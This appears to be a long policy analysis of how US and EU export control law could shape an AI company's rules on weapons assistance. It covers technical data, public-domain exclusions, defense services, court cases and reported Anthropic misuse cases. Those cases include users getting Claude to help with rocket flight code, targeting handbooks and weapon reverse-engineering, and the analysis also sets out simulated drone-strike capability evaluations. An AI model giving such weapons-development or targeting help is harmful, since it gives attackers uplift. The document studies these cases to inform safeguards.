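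The functional wording leaves a gap for radar jammers. The munitions list covers equipment that feeds false signals into radar or hinders an adversary's electronics, and gives jamming as an example. A jammer destroys nothing, so it probably falls outside "lethal or destructive force", although it may be what lets a bomber reach its target. Other parts of Anthropic's policy forbid disrupting transport and telecommunications networks and interfering with military bases. Those rules would cover someone who jams an airport, but an engineer designing a jammer for an air force isn't disrupting anything yet. If Anthropic wants to keep Claude out of that work, it could add jammers by name. It could also copy the list entry's exclusion for equipment that protects satellite navigation from jamming and false signals, since delivery drones need that equipment too.

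Anthropic's policy is stricter than the munitions list on hunting rifles. The list covers fully automatic firearms, silencers, and firearms with built-in automatic tracking or firing, and leaves ordinary sporting rifles to the Commerce Department. Under Anthropic's wording, any rifle is designed to deliver lethal force. Adopting the legal line would let gunsmiths use Claude to work on sporting rifles. Anthropic has a reason to hesitate, though, because the munitions list is meant to keep military advantages from going abroad and was never meant to cover everything that can kill someone at home.

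### When the list is out of date

Export control lists lag behind the market. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) that drone controls had "not kept pace" with commercial products. Until that month, an American exporter generally needed a licence to send a drone that could fly for 45 minutes and cope with gusty wind anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The January rule removed that requirement for most of the Wassenaar countries. In August the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours and dropped the wind tolerance criterion, so the same drone could go to most of the world without a licence.

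A threshold can also be too high. The missile regime was first designed to control nuclear delivery, and a small drone with an explosive charge falls far below its 500-kilogram threshold. But governments don't rely on one threshold. The munitions list covers the small drone because it is armed. The regulations also let the State Department add an article that gives a critical military or intelligence advantage, without waiting for a new category.

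Another way to regulate cheap hardware is to control its sensitive components, as the August rule does. Steptoe notes that short-endurance drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors remain under the stricter controls, so that buyers can't obtain a restricted sensor by buying a cheap drone that contains it. *U.S. Commerce Department Streamlines Drone Export Controls* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) found that the rule tightened a few controls while loosening many.

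International thresholds are harder to change, and the United States has tended to reinterpret them. Since 2020 it has treated some Category I drones as Category II if they can't exceed 800 kilometres an hour, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) describes this step as unilateral. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls for more radical reform, arguing that supplying chosen partners with American missiles and drones is part of the solution.

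That is an argument about who should have weapons. The drones are as dangerous as before, so an AI company would be wrong to relax its rules just because the US government relaxed its own. But a company that borrows a threshold can revise it without persuading a group of governments, so it has less excuse for keeping a bad one.

### When the list is too broad

The American satellite industry is the standard cautionary example for broad lists. In 1995 and 1996, Chinese rockets failed while carrying satellites built by two US companies, Hughes and Loral, and engineers from the companies helped investigate the failures. Many in Congress feared that the engineers' advice would also improve China's missiles. Congress responded with a law that moved commercial communications satellites from Commerce Department control to the munitions list in March 1999. After that, American manufacturers needed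 State Department approval for routine sales and technical discussions, even with allies, and a European competitor began to advertise satellites as "ITAR-free".

American manufacturers blamed the rules for lost business. They were probably right in part, but satellite orders also slumped after the telecoms crash, and the two effects are hard to separate. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues more broadly that overzealous controls reduce revenue, disrupt supply chains and strain alliances, and concludes that any future controls on AI should be narrow.

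The government eventually accepted much of this criticism. The State Department (2013) set out to make the munitions list more "positive" by describing articles by name or measurable features and relying less on catch-alls. Congress restored the president's power to move satellites off the munitions list, and in 2014 most commercial ones returned to Commerce, in the spacecraft entries that exporters now check alongside the 600 series. Defenders of controls can point out that this was far from abolition, since Commerce still requires licences for many satellite exports and Congress kept its ban on sending satellites to China.

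For AI companies, the most useful part of the episode may be its origin in a complaint that Hughes and Loral had given advice on a failed launch. Both companies later paid penalties to settle charges over that advice. Moving the satellites to another list was a blunt way to control what engineers said. After its own test, the Yemeni cell wanted the same kind of advice from Claude about a rocket whose flight computer would not appear by name on any munitions list.

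## General science, public information and technical data

The ITAR control spoken or written advice about a failed rocket through both their definition of "technical data" and their rules on assistance. The assistance rules can apply even when all the facts are public. The definition of technical data is useful to an AI company mainly for its exclusions, because its drafters also had to allow for physics lessons, libraries and sales brochures.

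### Technical data under the ITAR

eCFR's *Technical data* defines technical data mainly as information "required" to design, develop, produce, manufacture, assemble, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a defense article. The definition also covers classified information about military items, inventions under a government secrecy order, and software "directly related" to a defense article.

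Information needed for any one of the ten activities is technical data, so a repair manual for a missile launcher qualifies even if nobody could build a launcher from it. Anthropic's clauses don't mention repair or maintenance, so they don't clearly cover a request for Claude to find the fault in a broken launcher.

The ITAR definition excludes "general scientific, mathematical, or engineering principles commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities". The Kalman filter easily qualifies. A method covered in only one specialised course might not, since it is neither general nor commonly taught. In 2015 the Commerce Department proposed copying this wording into the EAR, and 27 commenters objected that courses with advanced or novel content could lose their protection. Commerce kept its older rule, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration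 Regulations* (2016). That rule exempts whatever an academic institution releases through a catalogue course or its associated teaching laboratory. It is of little use to an AI company, because a chat isn't a course and anyone can claim to be enrolled in one. The ITAR exclusion is easier to apply because it depends on the content, which the company can see.

The definition also excludes public-domain information, which is identified partly by where a person could find it. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the list of places: newsstands and bookshops, unrestricted subscriptions, public libraries, patent offices, and open conferences in the United States. Information also qualifies if the responsible government department has approved its release, or if it comes from fundamental research at an American university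 and scientists ordinarily publish such results. The list mentions second-class mail but not the internet, but in *Public Domain (ITAR)* the University of Washington tells researchers that websites without access controls count.

Uploading a document does not settle whether it was lawfully made public, though. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed a definition of "public domain" that would exclude technical data released without authorisation. Many commenters opposed that provision, and the current definition doesn't contain it. But a person who posts controlled drawings may still have made an unlicensed export, so a publicly available document can be one that should not have been released.

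The ITAR also exclude "basic marketing information on function or purpose" and general system descriptions of defense articles from their definition of technical data. This exclusion lets people discuss real weapons. A manufacturer can advertise that its missile shoots down aircraft and homes on heat, and an AI model could explain the same to a user. The definition gives no examples of a "general" description, so how much more detail one can include is a matter of judgement.

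### Controlled technology under the EAR

The EAR's counterpart to technical data is "technology", which has a much broader definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines it as information "necessary" to develop, produce, use or service an item, including ordinary consumer products. Most entries on the Commerce Control List then limit the control to technology "required" for a listed item, meaning only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance, characteristics or functions.

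BIS explains "required" technology with an imaginary product that export controls cover only if it operates at 400 MHz or more. Methods A, B and C let a manufacturer reach 399 MHz, and adding methods D and E lets it reach 400 MHz. Only D and E are therefore "required", although the manufacturer needs all five. They remain "required" even if a harmless product also uses them.

Many control list entries name a kind of item without setting a numerical threshold. For these, whether technology is "required" depends on what makes the item that kind of thing. For a military aircraft, BIS treats any technology peculiar to making the aircraft "for military use" as required, however minor it is. The Federal Register gives the example of a company that makes a switch for civil aircraft and later modifies it for a military one. Technology common to both switches stays under the civil entry, and only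 the additional or different technology falls under the military entry.

The same split works well for the two drone engineers. Both drones use the filter, so it stays unrestricted. Only the armed drone has a routine that steers it into a target. A classifier that looked for such additions would not flag most of the parcel engineer's work.

"Peculiarly responsible" is still difficult to interpret. In 2015, BIS proposed a separate definition, built on the same catch-and-release pattern as "specially designed". Twelve commenters called it confusing and said it would greatly expand the controls. BIS withdrew it and relied on the 400 MHz example, so most of the EAR's information controls depend on a phrase that is illustrated but not defined. BIS gives another illustration for the entry on equipment that sets off explosive charges electrically. The entry doesn't cover a garage door opener, which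 also sends a coded signal but lacks the properties that distinguish such equipment.

The bigger weakness for an AI company is that "required" covers only the information that makes an item controlled, and a weapon builder may need help with something else. A manufacturer who can't get method A to work will never reach 400 MHz. Some of the Yemeni cell's work on its autopilot was ordinary engineering of this kind, and a rule limited to "peculiarly responsible" information would have let the cell ask for help with it.

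The EAR's definition of "use" causes a different problem because it joins operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing with "and". According to the Federal Register, information must cover all six before it falls under an entry that controls "use" technology, though some entries list one or more of the six separately. This requirement makes some sense for a complete set of manuals, but a single chat answer will almost never meet it. An AI company that copied the definition would exempt nearly every question about operating a weapon, so it should join the activities with "or", as the ITAR does.

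Like the ITAR, the EAR exclude published information, and they expressly count posting on a public website as publication. One commenter called this a "loophole", since the site might be obscure and the posting brief. BIS confirmed that published technology is outside the EAR. Another commenter noted that the definition doesn't address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and left that to other laws.

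The EAR also excludes fundamental research. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The results must also be intended for publication. If a company later decides to keep them secret, they come under the EAR again. Controlled information that researchers receive for a project stays controlled even if the project is academic.

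The EAR excludes system descriptions only if they are "non-proprietary." Five commenters wanted BIS to drop that word. BIS kept it and suggested asking whether the owner would readily share the technology with competitors. People who grade a classifier's decisions could apply this test to an answer without knowing anything about the user. For example, a missile company would let a rival read a textbook derivation of the Kalman filter, but would not share the settings from its own flight tests.

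### The nuclear exception

American law is stricter about nuclear weapons. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the federal judge Warren (1979) quoted the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data, which covers "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to generate energy. Data is exempt only if the government has declassified it or removed it from the category.

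The definition has no exclusion for what universities teach or what a person works out alone. The government considers information that meets the definition "born classified". Goodale (1979) explained in *‘Born Classified’* that, under this theory, prosecutors don't have to show that an official classified the information or that anyone leaked it. Read literally, the definition could cover a weapon concept that an AI model derived from ordinary physics, although no court has had to decide that.

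The Energy Department's separate Part 810 rules govern American help to foreign nuclear programmes. They are strict, covering technology for ordinary power reactors as well as anything close to a bomb, but they treat public information more as the EAR does. According to Stony Brook University's summary, they exclude publicly available information and technology and the results of fundamental research. However, the rules' definition of fundamental research leaves out industrial development, design and production when companies or governments ordinarily restrict the results.

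Restricted Data would be a poor model for most of a weapons policy. A rule covering "all data concerning the design of drones" would cover much of an aerospace degree. Even for nuclear physics, the category works only because the government has declassified a great deal, and a company that adopted it would need its own list of permitted subjects. The approach fits nuclear weapons better than drones because one mistake could kill so many people and few civilian users need the design details. Much the same reasons apply to biological and chemical weapons, except that far more civilians work with the underlying science.

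### Four disputes in court

Courts have considered the boundary between weapons information and protected speech several times since the 1970s, usually because someone argued that the government's definition was too broad.

The State Department refused Edler Industries, a Californian company with expertise in heat-resistant rocket parts, a licence to help a French firm, but the company went ahead anyway. A trial court convicted the company and its head, Vernon Edler. In 1978 an appeal court overturned the convictions and ordered a new trial. It read the law as covering only technical data "significantly and directly related" to specific articles on the munitions list. If the information also had peaceful uses, the exporter broke the law only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use.

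Edler narrowed the rule, but exporting unclassified information could still be illegal. George Posey sold technical data on military and commercial aircraft to contractors in the United States and abroad. The data was unclassified, and he generally got it from the government through freedom of information requests. On appeal, Norris (1989) upheld his convictions under the Arms Export Control Act and the sanctions on apartheid South Africa.

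The government's own lawyers also doubted that the ITAR could apply to everyone. In *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, the Justice Department (1981) accepted licensing for people who help foreign enterprises acquire or use technology, as Edler had. But it concluded that a licence requirement was presumptively an unconstitutional prior restraint (a ban on speech before it takes place) for speakers with no foreign connection who merely have grounds to believe that foreigners might take the data abroad and make arms with it. It advised the State Department to narrow the proposed rule before a court did.

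In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that anyone who searched diligently could already find everything in it. The government replied that much of it wasn't public, and that public facts can become dangerous when a writer combines them. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, testified in writing that the public literature did not contain the concepts in the manuscript. Judge Warren agreed that some of the concepts were new, and blocked publication.

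Warren went further than he needed to, writing that even if some of the information was public, Morland had needed expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones and to ask the right questions. He recalled that the physicist G. I. Taylor had calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a country needs a large industry to build a hydrogen bomb, but that it might let a medium-sized country "by-pass blind alleys".

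No higher court ever ruled on this reasoning. Other newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November 1979, as Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. Defenders of the injunction can argue, as Warren did, that delay has value even when secrecy eventually fails. Critics can argue that the information was hardly secret, since several people assembled it within months.

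Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Encryption was then on the munitions list. In October 1993 the State Department told him that the program, the paper and his instructions for using the program were all defense articles. After he sued, the department said it had meant only the two source code files. A trial judge held in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeal panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing took place.

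Defense Distributed, a Texas company, put files for a 3D-printed pistol online. In 2013 the State Department told it to take them down while officials decided whether they were technical data, and the company later sued. In 2016 an appeals court declined to suspend the rules while the case continued. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish the files. Several states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement.

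The EAR generally exclude published information from control. When control of most ordinary firearms moved to the Commerce Department in 2020, the new rules made an exception for files that someone posts online in a form "ready for insertion" into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm, or its frame or receiver (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Published articles about gunsmithing remain exempt, as do drawings that a machinist would have to interpret. The EAR also still control some published encryption software, for reasons that go back to disputes like Bernstein's.

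These cases limit governments, not private companies, but they deal with problems that AI companies also face. The gun-file exception is probably the most useful result for a usage policy, because a model can either explain a control algorithm or provide the finished program, and only the program is ready to load onto a flight computer.

### A ladder of requests

The table follows one subject from classroom teaching to a particular weapon, to make the exclusions easier to compare. The recipient is a foreign person, so that American export law would apply to technical data.

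| Request | Likely to be technical data? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The equations for a thrown ball, including air resistance | No | Schools and universities commonly teach them |
| Code for a Kalman filter with invented sensor errors | No | The same |
| What a named missile is for and broadly how it finds its target | No | Basic function and general system description |
| An explanation of a published journal article on missile guidance | No | Public domain, however advanced |
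| An estimate of a missile's range from press photographs | Probably not | New, but nobody needs it to build or operate the missile |
| A filter fitted to the sensors of a parcel drone | No, unless the drone is itself a defense article | Not required for a weapon, though the EAR may control some sensors |
| Published methods selected and adapted for a guided rocket that the user describes | Probably yes | The adapted design is new, and it is for a defense article |
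| Filter values tuned to the measured behaviour of a named missile | Yes | Required for that missile, and not public |

Harder mathematics doesn't necessarily make a request more dangerous. The mathematics in the journal article may be far harder than that in the guided rocket's filter. Looking for the names of weapons doesn't help much either, because three harmless requests concern missiles and the parcel drone's filter looks a lot like the rocket's.

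The example with the photographs is the arms-control analyst's case from earlier, and it resembles Taylor's calculation. The analyst's estimate isn't public, so the public-domain exclusion doesn't cover it. It is still permitted because it isn't "required" for any of the ten activities. This is a good reason for a usage policy to include both tests, since a company that exempted only published facts would refuse to help the analyst, with no obvious gain in safety.

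The line between explaining the article and adapting it is the hardest to enforce. Suppose a user asks how the article's method would change for a vehicle with a noisier sensor, then for a faster vehicle, and then for one that matches a particular rocket, which the user may never mention. Each answer goes a little further beyond the published text, and the model may not detect when it has moved from explaining the method to adapting it.

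### Should public information always be allowed?

Users often defend a refused request by saying that the answer is in the library. Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. A ban on weapons help is worth having only where the model gives people uplift, meaning an ability that they wouldn't have without it.
2. Anyone can already obtain public information.
3. A model that passes on public information therefore gives no uplift.
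4. Refusing to pass it on has a cost, because students, reporters, engineers and arms-control analysts all need it.
5. A usage policy should therefore always allow it.

Export law is broadly consistent with the conclusion, at least for information on its own. The fourth premise is also very strong. Most people who ask how missiles work will never build one, and a company that refused to tell them would look foolish if a search engine answered the same question.

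The second premise is weaker than it seems. The law treats information as public if people could obtain it, even if a given person never would. Posey's customers paid him for documents that he generally got by asking the government, so finding and obtaining them evidently had some value. The commenter who worried about obscure websites made a similar point. In practice, though, a model that finds an obscure document mostly saves its user time, and it may not save much for a single fact.

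The third premise has a more serious problem when a request involves many facts. Morland's article was alarming because he had separated the right facts from the wrong ones. A country's weapons engineers may spend years on ideas that don't work, and someone who tells them which published approach to drop has helped them without disclosing anything secret. In 1979 this sorting took a person with Morland's patience, but a model can now do some of it for anyone who asks.

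Anthropic describes an Iran-linked user who had Claude compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces from public material. The sources included captions on official military photographs, ship and aircraft transponder codes, and scripts for querying commercial satellite images. A handbook that arranges such captions by target is useful to someone planning an attack, even if each caption is harmless on its own and every entry links to its public source.

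When a model adapts a published method to a new rocket, the result is neither published nor commonly taught, so the argument above doesn't apply, even if the model used only public sources. The ITAR exclude information in the public domain, but they don't extend that exclusion to whatever someone later makes from it. Companies train their models largely on public text, so if a policy exempted everything derived from public information, the ban would cover almost nothing that a model produced.

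A good reply to the point about selection, in favour of a generous rule, is that every literature review and every good teacher selects and combines information, and the law leaves them alone unless they go on to help a foreign weapons programme. If synthesis by itself were suspect, a company could refuse almost any useful answer about military technology. Warren's reasoning has no obvious limit, and he applied it to a hydrogen bomb, where he thought a mistake could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation". Applying it to an account of why early guided missiles missed would be much harder to justify.

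The reply is a sound argument against a general ban on synthesis, but it doesn't show that a model should choose the guidance method for a rocket the user is building. The best rule is probably to allow synthesis that explains a subject and restrict it when the result is a design choice, a set of parameter values or working code for a particular weapon. A company has reason to restrict even some explanations about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, because one success could be catastrophic.

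### Public research on a microwave weapon

Anthropic's case GTG-17003 is harder because the user did not design a weapon and, as far as Anthropic reports, had no secret information. The user, based in China, described themselves as a defence intelligence writer who edited an internal publication and led a team of three. Over dozens of sessions, they asked Claude about directed-energy weapons, which attack with beams of energy. One of these, a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon for use against drone swarms, had become public only days earlier.

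Claude drafted briefings in Chinese for restricted circulation among senior party, military or state security officials. The user drew on more than a dozen open and commercial databases, ranked sources by credibility, and drafted public disclosure requests to a foreign military programme office. Claude also compiled a 23-page report on another country's microwave programmes and helped map the reported ownership of suppliers. The user particularly wanted to work out which microwave-generating device the weapon used and who supplied it, and kept revising the probabilities as evidence came in. According to Anthropic, the aim was to reverse-engineer the weapon, develop countermeasures and compare it with Chinese systems. Anthropic banned the account.

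Export law would not restrict most of this material. The description of the new weapon was public, and the ownership of a supplier is business information, which nobody needs in order to design or repair anything. But the identification of the device was a new conclusion and might help an engineer copy the weapon. Anthropic's account doesn't show whether it was specific enough to be "required" for building the weapon, though a supplier's name alone surely wouldn't be.

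Anthropic doesn't name the rule that the user broke. It lists the case among its weapons cases but separates it from those in which users developed weapons software. The user's location may have been enough to break the rules, since Anthropic cited its policy on supported regions when it banned another Chinese user, who was working on an anti-torpedo system. If so, other users can learn little from the case about what the weapons clauses mean.

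Suppose a reporter in London asked Claude for the same things. Defence journalists often try to identify components and suppliers, as do researchers who track arms sales or sanctions. They would consult many of the same databases as the Chinese editor and might reach the same conclusion about the device. A rule about information would have to treat the reporter and the editor alike, so if Anthropic restricted help with public information enough to exclude the editor, it would exclude the reporter too.

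The ban still seems reasonable, because a plan to reverse-engineer a weapon and defeat it is part of weapons development, and the briefings were meant for people who could act on them. Since these reasons concern purpose and recipient, an AI company that wants to prohibit such work should write a rule about those rather than change its definition of technical data.

### What a usage policy could borrow

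The ITAR's exclusion for commonly taught principles could go into a usage policy almost word for word. It protects the requests that an overly strict classifier is most likely to block by mistake, and reviewers can tell whether it applies by reading the answer. The exclusion for general system descriptions is nearly as useful. Because the legal text doesn't explain what counts as "general", a company would want to add examples, such as what a weapon is for, what type of guidance it has and how it performed in a war.

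The "required" test is worth borrowing for classifiers. Staff could apply it as in the comparison of the civil and military switches, by asking what an answer adds that an ordinary civilian version of the project wouldn't need. If it adds nothing, the information is probably fine, and any remaining objection has to rest on the user's intent. The test should apply to each activity separately, as the ITAR's does, and the list of activities should include repair and maintenance.

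The exemption for public information needs to be narrower than in export law. A company could let a model quote, summarise and explain published material, including advanced material, but end the exemption once the model adapts that material to a particular weapon. It could also borrow the gun-file exception and withhold the exemption from anything ready to run or manufacture as part of a weapon, even if the same file is online. Blocking files that anyone can download would take little from users and add little safety, though it would also stop the model from repairing a faulty file or converting it for different equipment.

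Fundamental research needs the most caution. The EAR's exclusion for it depends largely on whether the researchers are free to publish and intend to. BIS advises that even the licensing rules of the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations, cannot apply to a collaboration limited to fundamental research. This protects open science, but the intention to publish is a poor guide to whether a result is dangerous. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and to select for virulence in live animals. The named researchers appeared to be civilians, though a military institute was to host the work. If they had intended to publish everything, the results could have counted as fundamental research.

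Conventional weapons carry less risk than biological, chemical or nuclear ones, so a company could count an intention to publish in the user's favour. A student writing a thesis on missile guidance, for example, has an obvious reason to ask detailed questions. But a model usually can't check whether the thesis exists, and a user can easily invent a forthcoming paper. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, publication would give the dangerous result to more people, so a usage policy should not make an exemption for it.

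## Assistance as a regulated act

The ITAR control help with weapons separately from information about them. eCFR's *Defense service* defines that help mainly as assisting a foreign person, including by training, in any of 15 activities involving a defense article. These cover creating the article (design, development, engineering, manufacture, production and assembly), keeping it working or changing it (testing, repair, maintenance and modification), using it (operation, processing and use) and disposing of it (destruction and demilitarization). The definition also covers supplying technical data to foreign persons and training foreign forces, even by correspondence course.

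Several of the 15 activities mean nearly the same thing, so a helper can't avoid the rule by calling design work "engineering". The list also covers taking weapons apart, so an American who advises a foreign government on scrapping old shells needs permission. This makes sense for the U.S. government, which wants to know who is handling the shells. An AI company has less reason to care and could leave that activity out of its policy.

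### Public facts and controlled help

The State Department must approve a defense service before anyone provides it. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services*, this holds even if all the information the helper relies on is in the public domain. Brown University's *Defense Services* warns its faculty that even fundamental research results can become part of a defense service if used to train or aid a foreign military unit. Under the eCFR's rules on technical data, a licence to export the data also doesn't by itself permit technical assistance.

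This makes sense because an expert can apply public knowledge to a specific problem. An engineer who has read a textbook on control theory, for example, can examine a rocket's flight log and find the mistake. Congress was worried about that kind of help when Hughes and Loral investigated the failed Chinese launches. In 2014, the State Department added help with launch failure analysis to the munitions list's entries for rockets and spacecraft, according to its account a year later.

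Companies submit a proposed agreement that describes the weapon, the assistance, the countries and the duration. Once the department approves it, they can generally provide the assistance without further licences. This suits engineering work, where nobody can list every question in advance.

### Attempts to redraw the definition

In 2011 the State Department concluded that its definition covered help that didn't warrant control. It proposed a narrower version, and 39 parties commented. The department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013) then proposed that help with most of the listed activities count only if it used "other than public domain information".

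Five commenters wanted confirmation that a collection of public facts is still public. The department agreed that using publicly available information wouldn't be a defense service, but added that people can seldom combine public data for use on a defense article without drawing on proprietary information or creating a data set that isn't itself public. This caveat greatly limits the concession, and it describes fairly well what an AI model does when it adapts published methods to a particular rocket.

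The 2015 proposal replaced the public-domain test with one based on the helper's background. Help with producing, testing or modifying a weapon would count as regulated assistance only if the helper already knew American technical data about it. The State Department would have presumed such knowledge in anyone who had accessed the data or helped to develop a weapon in the same paragraph of the munitions list. Help with development would count regardless of what the helper knew, because the department thought such work inherently advances another country's military capacity.

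A background test works much better for a retired missile engineer than for an AI model. To apply it to a model, a company would have to find out whether its enormous training dataset included any controlled documents, such as the controlled drawings that people sometimes post online. Even then, the company wouldn't learn much about the risk, since a model can do a lot of weapons engineering with textbook methods. The part of the proposal that covers development regardless of background would be more useful to an AI company.

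State Department (2024) proposed to extend controls to help with foreign military operations and intelligence work even when no defense article is involved, so that planning a campaign or analysing intelligence for a foreign force would need approval. It also proposed to add "disabling" and "degradation" to the list of activities, to make clear that the rules cover cyberattacks on weapons.

Intelligence help would be regulated only if the helper gave it "for compensation", which could include gifts, lodging or political favours. The department added this condition to exclude hobbyists who share or comment on public satellite images of the war in Ukraine. A paid AI subscription would presumably count as compensation and a free account might not, even though the model could give both users the same analysis. An AI company should therefore leave this condition out of its policy.

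The old definition was still in force in June 2026, 15 years after the department called it overly broad.

### "Support" and "technical assistance"

Under the EAR, eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* forbids Americans to "support" certain weapons programmes without a licence. The rule covers chemical and biological weapons anywhere, nuclear explosives and missiles in certain countries, and plants that make chemical weapons precursors. It also covers military intelligence bodies in a group of countries that includes China and Russia. "Support" includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist or benefit one of these end uses or users, even if no American product or technical data changes hands.

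The rule defines help very broadly but covers only a short list of objects, which doesn't include rifles or grenade-dropping quadcopters. A usage policy could similarly define help broadly for weapons that can kill thousands of people and more narrowly for conventional weapons.

Commerce denies a licence for support that would make a "material contribution" to one of the listed weapons programmes. This standard is close to what AI companies mean by uplift, and it would let a reviewer ignore trivial help. It is harder to apply in a chat, because the reviewer has to know what the programme already has to judge what an answer adds.

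Commerce also treats public information more leniently than State does, although its regulation expressly exempts published information only from the part about computer chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) described a longstanding policy of not applying the support rules to published material, university courses or fundamental research. It proposed adding that policy to the definition and extending the rules to cover help for the armed forces of more than 20 countries. The regulation in force in August 2026 contains neither change.

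The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation defines "technical assistance" as technical support with repair, development, manufacture, assembly, testing, maintenance or any other technical service, including advice and training given by telephone or electronically. This definition would closely fit a model's help with flight code.

The European duty is much narrower than the definition. A provider needs authorisation only if the authorities have told it that the listed dual-use items it is helping with are, or may be, for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. If the provider is aware of such a use, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether it needs authorisation. A European company that unknowingly helped a weapons programme would therefore not have broken this rule, whereas the American definition of a defense service doesn't refer to what the helper knew.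 The European rule also exempts transfers of public-domain information.

### What a model does for an engineer

An official can check a drawing against the munitions list before it leaves the country. Help from a coding model, however, can come over several exchanges. For example, a user might ask for flight software, test it, and give the model the log after the vehicle crashes. The model then finds that a minus sign is missing and adds it.

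The correction is a single minus sign. It would be strange to call that technical data, but providing it may be the assistance that gets the rocket to fly. The definition of a defense service easily covers this exchange, since it includes testing, repair and modification.

The data rules would cover the finished program, but the two approaches differ on the intermediate steps, such as planning a test, diagnosing a failure or advising the user to abandon a method.

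Anthropic's drone-software evaluations of September 2026 show how many of those steps a model can now take alone. Anthropic gave each model a written brief, some basic programming libraries and a simulated quadcopter that had a camera and noisy sensors and flew in wind. After each launch, the model received the data a human engineer would collect from a test flight, including the flight path, sensor logs and camera images, and could revise its code. It had a fixed number of launches and no internet access or human partner.

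In one test, the drone started a few hundred metres from a vehicle on a road and had to hit it without satellite positioning. Anthropic ran nine settings that varied the vehicle's movement, its colours and the objects around it. Each model had five trials per setting and 12 launches per trial, or 540 launches in all.

| Model | Parked, highly visible vehicle | Vehicle at road speed | All nine settings |
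|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese, open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

Opus 5's two headline figures, 80% and 20%, are both accurate, but quoting either alone would mislead because the model did well on the easy version and poorly on most of the others. When the vehicle's colours blended into the background, Opus 5 hit it on 8% of launches and no other model hit it at all. All five models failed nearly every time against camouflage, evasive driving and decoys.

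The percentages count every launch, including a model's first attempts, so they partly measure how quickly it arrived at working code and probably understate how good the final program was. The 12 launches in a trial also share much of their code, so 540 launches are weaker evidence than 540 independent attempts would be.

How the models worked is more relevant to export law than their scores. Opus 5 changed about 9% of its code between launches, compared with 25% for Mythos Preview. It was also the only model that wrote its own small simulation of the drone, which let it test changes without using up a launch. Anthropic attributes some of Opus 5's advantage to its early choice of more advanced methods, including a Kalman filter. The advantage therefore came partly from knowing which public method to use and partly from careful testing and correction, and a rule about secret information would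 miss most of both.

The other two tests had similar results. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 dropped almost every payload within five metres of a stationary target. When the target was weaving and the wind was gusty, Opus 5 did this on 28% of flights and no other model exceeded 7%. In the navigation test, Opus 5 finished about a third of its flights within five metres of the destination when the satellite signal dropped out, but every model did badly when the signal was subtly false.

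Simulation limits what anyone can conclude from these numbers. The simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones, which made some of the work easier, but Anthropic could also make a vehicle harder to see than it would be on a real road. Some real drones have better cameras or a separate device that tracks the target, which would remove the main cause of failure in the harder settings. The simulation also leaves out hardware faults such as loose connectors.

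Anthropic regards the results as a lower bound, because a real user could search the internet, fly real tests and correct the model's mistakes. That is reasonable for the software, but someone would still have to obtain the parts and build the weapon. The tests establish that a model can do this work, but not how much a particular team would gain from it. Anthropic didn't measure that uplift directly, which would require comparing engineers who had the model with engineers who didn't. The Yemeni cell's rocket apparently failed despite Claude's help.

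### Who would be the exporter?

If a model's answer contains controlled information, applying export law requires deciding who exported it. In a 2009 opinion on cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the EAR's definition of an exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending of an item abroad.

Suppose a startup in Boston sells a drone-design assistant built on another American company's model, and a customer in Turkey uses it to get controlled technology. The model's developer may run the servers that produce the answer. The startup chose the customer, wrote the assistant's standing instructions and can close the account. The customer decided what to ask, but is not in the United States and so can't be the exporter under that definition. Each of the two companies could plausibly argue that the other is the exporter.

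The 2009 opinion found that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and that the provider isn't the exporter of data that its users produce. DeButts (2014) explains that a provider therefore doesn't have to police its servers, although the government will hold it responsible for what it does know. The "support" rule applies only if the provider knows that its service will directly assist a listed weapons activity.

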